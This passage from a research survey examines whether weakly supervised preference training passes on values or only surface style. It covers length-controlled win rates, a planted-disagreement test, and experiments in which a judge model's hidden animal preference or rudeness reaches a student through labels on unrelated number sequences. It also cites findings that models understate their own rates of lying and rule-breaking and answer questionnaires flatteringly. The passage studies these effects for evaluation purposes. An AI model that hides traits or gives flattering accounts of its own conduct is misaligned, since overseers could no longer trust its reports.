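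Newer work shows that the pattern depends on the training, and that a small number of changed tokens can reflect more than style. The Qwen Pilot Team studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a different task from preference training. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with one method and more than 98% with another, while supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. With reinforcement learning, the divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly near the end. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers recovered most of the improvement in accuracy, and the reverse swap removed it. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which also covers training on reasoning tasks, links the changed tokens to calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions.

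Training can also avoid concentrating the divergence early in the response. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training models to reason about safety, produced divergence that stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones. This shows that the change in the model's writing lasts throughout the response, but a new style of reasoning could produce the same pattern.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* separates the effect of position from that of wording by comparing each token's mean divergence with the average for the positions where it appears. If "However" averages 0.8 nats at positions that average 0.5, the word itself accounts for the remaining 0.3. *Nudging* (2024) reports that pretrained and chat models disagree more often where the pretrained model is uncertain, which is another reason some tokens change more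 than others.

None of these studies compares a weakly aligned student with a policy trained on human labels. Researchers could do so by giving both policies the same first sentence and measuring the divergence between their continuations. If the divergence drops to the level seen between two policies trained on identical labels, the original difference lay mostly in how the responses began. The test should include openings that refuse and openings that comply, because two policies can continue a refusal similarly but a harmful answer differently.

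## How much of the measured difference is surface style

Surface style is the length, formatting, tone and stock phrases of a response, all of which can change while the advice stays the same. If the crowd workers, teacher, student and evaluator all favour one style, the student can do well in every comparison so far without having learned anything about values.

Suppose the crowd workers choose the longer response on 60.6% of pairs, and the teacher has learned only to choose the longer one. Its labels then match the human ones on 60.6% of pairs, the rate that Tao and Li report. Because the teacher's labels always favour the longer response, DPO keeps pushing the student towards longer responses. The human labels favour it less consistently, so they push the other policy only until the longer response's implicit reward is about 0.43 above the shorter one's. If the gold model also gives longer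 responses higher scores, the student will outscore the policy trained on human labels, and the teacher's errors will do less harm than random ones.

Tao and Li observed both of these results, but another of their findings fits less well. They told GPT-4 to rate the "level of detail" of each response, so a student that wrote much longer answers should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons, but its win rate was close to 50%.

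### Better judgement or a taste for direct answers?

On the question about healthy vegetables, the teacher and the gold model both ranked the list of vegetables (6.82) above the response the crowd worker chose, which asked whether the user meant benefits or nutrients (3.25).

The teacher's choice looks better because the user's question was clear and the distinction between benefits and nutrients would hardly change the list. The answer begins "I'm not a doctor, but my guess is", so it wasn't preferred for false confidence. However, the same disagreement occurred when a user asked how a smart grid works. The crowd worker chose a response that ended by asking what the user meant by "smart grid", while the teacher and gold model preferred one that went straight to an explanation. Both models may have learned to favor direct answers from similar preference data. If so, the preference that led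 them to the better answer about vegetables would lead them to the worse one when a clarifying question is needed.

To tell whether the teacher recognises when a question is needed or just favours direct answers, researchers need two sets of prompts. In the first set, several people agree that the assistant should ask a question, as when a user asks "How much can I take?" without naming the medicine. The second set contains clear prompts. Each prompt comes with a clarifying question and a direct, confident answer. A model with good judgement would prefer the question in the first set and the answer in the second. If the teacher prefers the direct answer on 80% of the unclear prompts and 85% of the clear ones, it mostly favours direct answers whether or not the prompt is clear.

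Another test is to keep the answer's form but make its content worse, for example by having it recommend chips, onion rings, ketchup and pickles. If the gold model still scores the answer at about 6.82, most of the original 3.57-point lead came from form.

### Can a length rule reproduce the teacher's labels?

Tao and Li print five pairs on which the teacher and the crowd workers disagreed. Counting the words in each pair is a first check on whether the teacher simply prefers longer text.

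| Prompt | Words in teacher's choice | Words in human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy vegetables | 21 | 8 |
| How a pacemaker works | 129 | 56 |
| Why ladybirds are lucky | 24 | 86 |
| How a smart grid works | 80 | 74 |
| Life jackets for snorkelling | about 23 | 40 |

The teacher chose the longer response in three of the five hand-picked pairs, so it does not follow the length rule strictly. Those pairs can't show how often it chooses the longer response overall, but researchers can run the same count on every pair the teacher labelled. If "choose the longer response" matches the teacher's labels on 85% of pairs and the human labels on only 58%, the teacher has exaggerated a weak human tendency. Researchers should also check the teacher's accuracy on pairs of nearly equal length. If it falls from 60.6% to about 50% there, length explains most of what the teacher learned. A student trained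 on labels from the length rule would then be a useful control, because it would show how high a gold reward a policy can get from length alone.

A teacher can develop a length preference even if the crowd workers had none, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose training lowered the teacher's log-probability by an average of 0.02 per token on any text. A 50-token response then has a log-ratio of −1 and a 150-token response has −3, so the teacher prefers the shorter one. A small average increase per token would make it prefer the longer one.

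Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* that a weak model can pass on a preference that is only about length. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write summaries, with a reward of 0 for lengths between 20 and 30 and −1 for all others. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the change in the small model's log-probabilities. This method differs from DPO on a teacher's labels. The larger model kept to the length range about as well as one trained directly on the length reward.

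The student's summaries differed from the weak model's in their distribution of lengths, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that the student was doing more than imitating. But the reward measured only length. A student can therefore differ from its teacher, as Tao and Li's student did, and still have learned only a feature of style.

### Length-controlled win rates

The simplest precaution is to report the average length of each policy's responses on the same prompts, and how often it uses lists, headings, apologies and stock openings. A table of these figures should also include the teacher and both starting models. If the student averages 180 words and the policy trained on human labels averages 110, readers will know to distrust a small lead for the student.

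*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a length correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares models' answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Length easily affects the result. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

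Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. Applied to the two policies here, the probability that the student wins on prompt $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\Big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\Delta_x$ is the length of the student's response minus the length of the other policy's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so a difference of 1,000 words counts for little more than one of 500. The coefficient $\theta$ measures the student's general advantage and $\phi$ the effect of length. The last term allows for prompts of different difficulty, $\gamma_x$. To get the length-controlled win rate, researchers set $\Delta_x$ to zero, recalculate $p(x)$ for every prompt and take the average.

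Dubois and colleagues estimated each prompt's difficulty from more than 120 models. A study of two policies has only one comparison per prompt, so it would have to drop that term or borrow difficulty estimates from other models. Without the term, a simple case can be solved by hand. Suppose the student's response is 200 words longer on 800 prompts, where it wins 68% of the time, and 200 words shorter on 200 prompts, where it wins 42%. Its raw win rate is 62.8%. The standard deviation of the differences is 160 words, so the length feature is $\tanh(\pm 1.25) = \pm 0.85$. Taking log-odds gives two equations:

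$$\theta + 0.85\,\phi = 0.754, \qquad \theta - 0.85\,\phi = -0.323$$

The solution is $\theta \approx 0.22$ and $\phi \approx 0.63$. With equal lengths, the student would still win $\sigma(0.22)$, or about 55%, of comparisons. More than half of its lead came from length.

The calculation works only because the student's response was sometimes shorter. If it were 200 words longer on every prompt, no regression could separate the effect of length from the student's other advantages. Researchers would then have to generate new responses with the same length instruction for every policy.

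On AlpacaEval, the length correction narrowed the baseline model's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07). The concise answers may still lose because some left out useful information, and a length correction should not hide that. Win rates can also still be manipulated after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate still moved between 23% and 29% when the requested length changed.

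A cruder check averages the win rate on prompts where the student wrote more with the win rate on prompts where it wrote less. In the worked case this gives (68 + 42)/2 = 55%, the same answer as the regression. The average becomes unstable when either group is small.

### Formatting, tone and rewriting

Adding other features to the same regression, such as the difference in the number of bullet points or headings, produces a style-controlled win rate. Formatting can affect recent judges more than length or position does. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with identical content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of five judge models chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. With 30 pairs,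 each rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so 73% is not clearly different from the human rate.

Markdown is unlikely to explain Tao and Li's results if their policies write like the examples they print, which are all plain prose. Length is a more plausible cause. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant length biases in every reward model it tested, but a model built on DeBERTa favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. Tao and Li used a DeBERTa-based gold model for TL;DR and as an alternative evaluator for HH-RLHF, though it may not be the one tested in that paper. Researchers can check for an effect of length by scoring policies with two gold models that have opposite length biases. If the student leads under both, length is probably not the reason.

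Rewriting the responses can control for many style features at once, including ones that nobody thought to measure for a regression. A separate model rewrites both policies' responses in plain, neutral prose of similar length, with instructions to keep every claim and piece of advice. The judge then compares the rewritten versions. If the student's win rate falls from 60% to 51%, most of its lead came from style.

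The rewriting model can also change the content, for example by correcting a mistake or omitting a warning. People should therefore compare a sample of rewrites with the originals and count such changes for each policy. If the model corrects more of the student's mistakes than the other policy's, rewriting will make the student look better than it is.

### How far gains survive the controls

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports raw and controlled win rates for Tao and Li's method and for a new one called ConG. In ConG, the weak teacher writes the student's training responses, favouring at each step tokens that its own preference training made more likely. The student is trained to reproduce these responses, then trained with DPO to prefer them to its own. Because the student is trained on the teacher's text, it can copy the teacher's style more directly than in Tao and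 Li's pipeline.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, and their teachers were 3-billion-parameter models from the same families. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. AlpacaEval 2 controls for length, and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, controls for style more broadly.

| Student and benchmark | Tao and Li's method: raw gain | Controlled gain | ConG: raw gain | Controlled gain |
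|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 21.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 11.9 | 8.2 | 21.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 8.8 | 8.8 | 18.1 | 18.9 |

Between about half and all of each gain remains after controlling for surface style. In a smaller evaluation with human raters, the result was similar for the Qwen student trained by Tao and Li's method, which gained 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 before the control and 4.5 after it.

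One of the printed answers shows why improvements in accuracy and style are hard to separate. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the Qwen starting model named an ingredient of nylon. The ConG student named the correct polymer, but in a much longer answer with numbered headings, so a judge could have preferred it for its accuracy or for its length and formatting.

These figures compare students with their starting models, so they don't measure how much of a student's lead over a policy trained on human labels is style. Zhu and colleagues came closer to that comparison by training one Qwen2-7B model on the change in a weak model's probabilities and another directly on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by AI. On AlpacaEval 2, the weakly taught model led by 18.2 points before length control (26.7% against 8.5%) and by 12.7 points after it (26.8% against 14.1%), so about 70% of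 the lead remained. But when *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* retested the method using only text written by the weak model, the student did worse than its starting model.

### Imitation models that pleased raters

Before these experiments, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had shown in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* how much style can mislead human raters as well as automatic ones. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, collected mostly from public conversations. Crowd workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

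Results differed on tests of specific abilities. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% of questions correctly before training on the conversations and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT answered 31% correctly. Training on more conversations did not improve factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, but starting from a larger pretrained model did.

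The imitation models became much more like ChatGPT in form. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the pretrained model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%. A second sample from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time, so that imitation model matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as often as ChatGPT matched its own. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model answered a technical question with the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was wrong.

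Part of the drop on Natural Questions could be due to style. The test requires the answer to match the expected words exactly, so a correct answer inside a chatty sentence can count as wrong. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such declines partly to the difference between conversational training data and the tests. But that would not explain why the models failed to improve on the other tests.

The study is more useful as a caution about raters than as a direct prediction about weakly aligned students, because its models imitated text from a stronger system, while Tao and Li's student learned which of two existing texts a weaker model preferred. In both cases, raters who don't have time to check facts may reward an answer for sounding right.

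### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Results like these support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Gudibande and colleagues take a similar view, describing fine-tuning as a lightweight way to get a model to use what it already knows. Lin and colleagues' token comparisons also fit the hypothesis, since a chat model and its pretrained version usually ranked the same token first.

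Some results from weak-to-strong training suggest that part of the measured difference may be surface style. ConG raised the Qwen student's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 51.9%, but the student's scores hardly changed on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (71.8% to 71.4%), or on a set of school mathematics problems.

Later training can also change more than presentation. When Gudibande and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%. Some of that rise may come from learning the short answer format, but targeted training helped where training on general conversations did not. Zhu and colleagues' method raised an instruction-tuned Qwen2-7B from 41% to 47% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, while its MMLU score fell by half a point.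 The Qwen Pilot Team found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also improved accuracy by changing a small share of tokens.

The hypothesis therefore seems fairly accurate for broad knowledge after modest fine-tuning, but inaccurate for training aimed at a particular skill. We can infer little about values from it. Pretraining text includes honest advisers and swindlers, so a pretrained model can already imitate both. Training it to behave like the adviser may add no knowledge and still change what it does when a user asks for help with a fraud.

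### When style expresses values

A style control can remove the very difference that researchers want to find. Suppose two policies write responses of equal length on 800 ordinary prompts and win half the comparisons each. On 200 harmful requests, the student refuses in 20 words while the policy trained on human labels gives 200 words of instructions, and the judge prefers the refusal 90% of the time. The student's raw win rate is

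$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 58\%$$

A regression with only the general term and the length term fits these results perfectly with $\theta = 0$ and a negative length coefficient. Setting the length difference to zero gives a controlled win rate of 50%. The student's whole safety advantage disappears because refusing and writing less always occurred together.

Rewriting can cause the same problem. Removing "I'm not a doctor, but my guess is" from the vegetable answer does little harm, but removing it from advice about chest pain makes a guess sound like a diagnosis. A rewrite that makes every response direct would also delete the clarifying question from a conversation about an unnamed medicine. Gudibande and colleagues report that their models picked up a "safety and toxicity style" from ChatGPT. With more imitation data, the models produced less toxic text, partly because they learned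 to decline as ChatGPT did, so counting that change as only style would hide a difference in behavior.

Researchers should control for bullet points, bold text and greetings, because these rarely affect what a reader learns or what the assistant agrees to do. They should report refusals, warnings, hedges and clarifying questions separately. Longer answers can also contain more information, as the teacher's answer about pacemakers does, so researchers should publish win rates both with and without length control.

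Counts of hedges and refusals also need a baseline. A policy that adds "I'm not sure" to every answer will hedge often on difficult medical questions, but it will hedge just as often when asked for the capital of France. Comparing its hedging rate on uncertain questions with its rate on settled ones shows whether its hedging depends on how uncertain the answer is.

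## Testing whether values were carried over

If the teacher's labels and the human labels favour the same values, controlling for style does not show whether the student learned its good behaviour from its teacher or already had it after pretraining. A test can separate these explanations only if the two sets of labels differ on a known value while the responses match in style.

### A test with a planted disagreement

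Suppose the value being tested is candour about a user's plans. A user describes a plan to open a café, forgets to include rent in the budget, and asks what the assistant thinks. One response points out the missing rent, while the other encourages the user without mentioning it. Both are about 80 words long, warm in tone and free of lists, and several readers confirm that they differ in little except candour.

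Researchers write 3,000 pairs like this and use them as follows:

1. They mark the reassuring response as preferred in 1,000 pairs, add ordinary human-labelled data, and train the teacher on the mixture.
2. The teacher labels another 1,000 pairs. If it doesn't choose the reassuring response on most of them, the planting has failed and the student has nothing to learn.
3. They train the student on the teacher's labels. They train the other large policy on the same pairs with human labels, which favour the candid response. Both policies begin from the same starting model.
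4. They test all three models on the last 1,000 pairs, using implicit rewards to find which response each model prefers.

Let $v_T$, $v_S$ and $v_H$ be the shares of test pairs on which the teacher, the student and the human-label-trained policy prefer the candid response. The student's position between the other two is

$$P = \frac{v_H - v_S}{v_H - v_T}$$

$P$ is 0 when the student's share matches that of the policy trained on human labels, and 1 when it matches the teacher's. If the shares are 20% for the teacher, 35% for the student and 80% for the other policy, $P$ is 45/60, or 0.75. With 1,000 pairs its standard error is about 0.03, so the student is clearly closer to the teacher. The two sets of labels have to disagree for this test to work. If both favoured candour equally, $v_H$ and $v_T$ would be about the same, the denominator of $P$ would be close to zero, and no result for the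 student could show whose labels it had followed.

A policy may not generate the responses that its implicit reward scores highly, so the larger policies should also write their own answers to new prompts. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of answers that mention the flaw in the user's plan.

| Policy | Business plans in chat | Essays and poems in chat | Reviewing files as an agent |
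|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trained on human labels | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| Student | 32% | 36% | 48% |

This student learned from its teacher to reassure people in conversation, and it does so even on topics outside its training pairs. When it works as an agent, though, it behaves like its starting model. It therefore learned a conversational habit but not a value, which here means a disposition that persists when the setting changes.

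Researchers should then repeat the experiment with the labels reversed, so that the teacher favours candour and the human labels favour reassurance. If the student follows its teacher both times, the teacher's labels explain its behaviour. If it ends up candid both times, the starting model probably matters more than either set of labels.

An overall win rate could easily hide the difference in the table. If only 4% of the test prompts asked for an opinion and the policies were otherwise equal, the student would win about 49% of comparisons even if the judge always preferred candour.

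Testing with a planted value can show what labels carry when the signal is strong and consistent, but not that crowd workers' ordinary labels contain such a signal.

### Which stage of training sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give reasons to think that ordinary preference data often contain little signal about values. They measured values as stances, using 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

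Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early and sometimes greatly. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When it trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, neutrality hardly changed and support rose by 15 points. These changes matched the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

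Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report that this changed stances very little, because the chosen and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or wording. However, on UltraFeedback, DPO changed the probability of a stance by up to 13 points on the three topics in their table. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised support on climate change by 27 points, a larger shift than Alpaca produced on immigration.

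If the finding holds for Tao and Li's models, it changes how we should read their tie. Their two large policies first learned to imitate chosen responses from the same pairs. Where both responses in a pair take the same stance, the labeller's choice between them doesn't affect the policy's stance. The student and the policy trained on human labels would then have similar values even if the teacher had labelled the pairs at random. But Bhatia and colleagues studied newer models and contested public questions, so their results may not extend to matters such as refusing a dangerous request, where the responses in HH-RLHF sometimes differ.

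To test whether preference training can change values at all, the researchers built a dataset much like the planted test above. Qwen2.5-72B wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supportive response marked as preferred and others with the labels reversed. When the labels favoured support, they report that DPO shifted models towards support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, by zero. With the labels reversed, DPO moved Llama-3-3B only part of the way towards opposition, a stance the model had rarely taken after supervised fine-tuning.

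DPO can transmit a value if the pairs differ on it, but the starting model affects how far the policy moves. A student that stays close to its starting model may have received a weak signal, or a strong one that conflicted with what it had already learned. Running the planted test in both directions helps distinguish these cases. Bhatia and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, so we still need to test whether a small teacher can pass on such a value.

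### Traits carried by labels on unrelated text

The planted test assumes that a value passes through pairs about that value. Some experiments suggest that a trait can also pass through labels on unrelated text.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student continue sequences of numbers. It wrote five continuations for each prompt. A judge model then scored each continuation twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with a prompt telling it that it loved a particular animal, such as cats. The score was

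$$\log p(\text{numbers} \mid \text{loves cats}) - \log p(\text{numbers} \mid \text{neutral})$$

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred response, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected response. The student then trained on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO. The pairs contained only the student's own numbers and the judge's choices between them.

The researchers also trained a student on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control student on labels from a judge with no favourite animal. They asked each student, in 50 wordings, to name its favourite of five animals, and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows how preference for the judge's animal changed. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the figures appear to be percentage points.

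| Judge's animal | Judge's labels against control | Reversed labels against control | Difference | Difference after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The reversed labels provide the strongest evidence. Training on number sequences might change a model's answers about animals for many reasons, but both students trained on the same sequences with opposite labels. For cats and lions, the students' answers shifted towards the judge's animal with one set of labels and away from it with the other.

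The results are less consistent elsewhere. The effect for pandas was close to zero, and the student trained on the judge's labels favoured pandas more than the reversed student did on only 52% of question wordings. Magistrali and colleagues say the effect grows over repeated rounds of training. It grew with supervised fine-tuning but shrank for all three animals with DPO. They also tried a judge that read two sequences and named the one it preferred. When a system prompt was the only source of that judge's bias, the student trained on its labels favoured cats less than the reversed student did on every wording, the opposite of what transfer would produce. Their published error margins cover variation between question wordings but not between training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

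The judge's score has the same form as the implicit reward that Tao and Li's teacher used for labelling, so a weak teacher could pass on a trait in a similar way. However, the judge and student in this experiment were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model's labels can pass a trait to a much larger model.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested reinforcement learning with scores from a judge. The students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and each student's judge was a copy of its own base model with a preference for one animal. For every prompt, the student wrote eight lists of numbers or invented syllables. Each list's score was its log-probability under the judge, and training made the lists with above-average scores more likely.

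To isolate the trait, Kim and Choi trained students in pairs from the same starting weights, with judges that favoured different animals. Let $\Delta B_1$ and $\Delta B_2$ be the changes in how much more probable each student makes the first animal's name than the second's, measured as a difference in log-probability. The transfer is

$$S = \frac{\Delta B_1 - \Delta B_2}{2}$$

They ran 48 versions of the experiment and excluded two because the students broke the format rules too often. Transfer was statistically significant in 17 of the remaining 46 after correction for multiple tests. In two versions, they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared.

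The effects were small. A typical value of $S$, 0.035, means that the ratio between the two names' probabilities differs by about 7% between the paired students. Kim and Choi sampled written answers in 12 versions. The choice of animal changed in only two, and neither change remained significant after correction. Results were similar for judges told to love rudeness, harshness or persuasion. By the end of training, six of 12 versions showed significant transfer, but in two of those the student moved away from the judge's trait. Where the choices implied by a student's probabilities shifted toward the judge's trait, they shifted by at most one percentage point.

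Transfer also seems to depend on how closely the two models are related. When Kim and Choi replaced the judge with a model from the other family, no version gave a statistically significant result, and neither did any of 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges. These judges were similar in size to the student or larger, so these experiments don't test a weak teacher with a strong student.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between models of different sizes, although their students learned from a teacher's number sequences and not from preference labels. In 97% of runs where teacher and student were the same model, the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did. The figure was 18% when one model had 160 million parameters and the other 410 million. The median increase in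 those runs was 35.3 percentage points for identical models and 1.9 for models of different sizes. An OPT-125M teacher might therefore influence a larger OPT student through unrelated text, but the effect would probably be small. Planted value differences in relevant text seem a more pressing concern for this kind of training.

### Transfer to other preference datasets

A value should still guide a model when the prompts, writers and annotators change. Le and colleagues tested this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each teacher and its student on one dataset, then tested both on the others in the same category. All the models were reward models, so the results don't show how a policy would act.

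Let $A_w(S,E)$ be the accuracy of a teacher trained on dataset $S$ and tested on dataset $E$, and let $A_m(S,E)$ be its student's accuracy. Le and colleagues use three measures, where $T$ is a dataset that neither model trained on:

$$\mathrm{WRG} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\mathrm{AOG} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

$$\mathrm{NTS} = \mathrm{AOG} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)$$

Weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is the student's lead over its teacher on the dataset they trained on. Absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG) is its lead on a new dataset. The net transfer score (NTS) is the AOG minus any amount by which the student trails its teacher in accuracy on the original dataset. One student trained with a method called SEAM beat its teacher by 9.95 points on a new dataset but trailed it by 15.67 points on the original one, which gave it an NTS of −5.72.

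The table gives some of the results, in percentage points. The last column is for a remedy called ANCHOR.

| Student and training dataset | Lead on that dataset, plain | New dataset | Lead there, plain | Lead there, ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | RAIL | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 1.74 | Anthropic Helpful | 0.60 | 4.41 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Harmless | 1.48 | RAIL | 0.52 | 1.65 |
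| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | HelpSteer3 | 4.59 | 2.08 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | −3.06 | Anthropic Helpful | −0.04 | −2.61 |

The plain student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 combinations of student and new dataset. Its average lead was about 2.4 points on new datasets, compared with 1.2 on the datasets it had trained on. Part of that lead may come from the student's greater size. The first row shows an exception, in which a plain student beat its teacher by about three points on one harmlessness dataset but had no lead on another. Such cases support Le and colleagues' warning that success on the training dataset can mislead.

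ANCHOR keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. Each token in a response produces a hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. ANCHOR compares the student's final-layer hidden states, $h_t$, with those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2$$

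Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the full loss adds one such penalty for each of the two responses. The method reduced the students' average gap to the ceiling on new datasets from 6.37 points to 5.45, but it sometimes made transfer worse, as the last two rows of the table show.

If staying close to the pretrained model helps, some of the judgement that a student carries over to new data probably came from pretraining rather than from the teacher. Failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because the datasets differ in style as well as in what their annotators valued. For example, preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. Testing a student on a different dataset therefore can't replace a test in which only the value changes.

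Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, came closer to testing policies. They trained small Qwen teachers on helpfulness pairs, had them label harmlessness pairs, and used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on those labels. This is a natural version of the planted disagreement, since a teacher that has learned only to be helpful may prefer the answer that helps with a harmful request. Their method, RAVEN, combines several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. They report a 33% improvement over the best alternative on preference alignment, judged by GPT-4o win rates, which don't show how often each policy refuses a harmful request.

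### Questionnaires, forced choices and conduct

Researchers can measure a policy's values by asking it about them, by making it choose between options, or by watching what it does in a task. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses "stated preferences" for the principles a model states and "revealed preferences" for the pattern in its decisions. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ.

Questionnaires need the least effort. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how closely each of 40 described people resembles them, on a six-point scale. The answers give scores for ten values from a psychological theory. The method's weakness is that the items make it obvious what they measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that models recognise the target and answer in socially desirable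 ways, and that their profiles don't reliably describe how they behave with users. A student and a policy trained on human labels could both describe themselves as honest because their training data included examples of how assistants are supposed to answer.

Forced choices make it less obvious which value is being tested. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, then repeated each dilemma with the values behind the actions named. Consistency often increased with alignment training and model size. A large student may therefore give steadier answers than a small teacher even if both favor the same values. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers elicit its values.

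Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how well a model's statements predict its conduct. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking an organisation's rules and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each evaluation covers many conditions, such as different school subjects, and the researchers measured how often each of 12 models misbehaved (or, in one evaluation, answered correctly) in each condition. They then correlated those rates with several kinds of prediction:

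| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate of its own rate, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's estimate for capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model's choice of which of two situations is riskier | 0.22 |
| The model's estimate of its own rate, after seeing the test items | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for AI agents in general, after seeing the test items | 0.28 |
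| The model's behaviour in newly generated scenarios | 0.14 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

These correlations concern differences between conditions for a single model. A questionnaire might still show that two policies learned from different labels, even if it can't predict when either will misbehave. In the café example, the student might agree less often that an adviser should mention every flaw. That would be evidence that the labels changed its answers about candour, but researchers would still have to check whether its advice mentions the rent.

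A model's behaviour is the most direct evidence of its values, but observing it in a few invented scenarios isn't enough. Blandfort and Pawar had a model generate new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, and behaviour in these scenarios hardly predicted behaviour in the evaluation itself. The exception was a set of tests of agents acting against their instructions or their users' interests, where the correlation reached 0.56. They also estimate that differences between models account for up to 97% of the reliable variation in tests of whether agents follow an organisation's policies, but only about 4% in tests of ability. Agent tasks are therefore better than ability tests for finding a difference between two policies.

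A conduct test should include several wordings, formats and settings for each conflict, with enough prompts to report each separately. Researchers can split the prompts at random and check that both halves rank the policies in the same order. If the rankings differ, the test is too noisy to rank the policies.

### When matching behaviour may be enough

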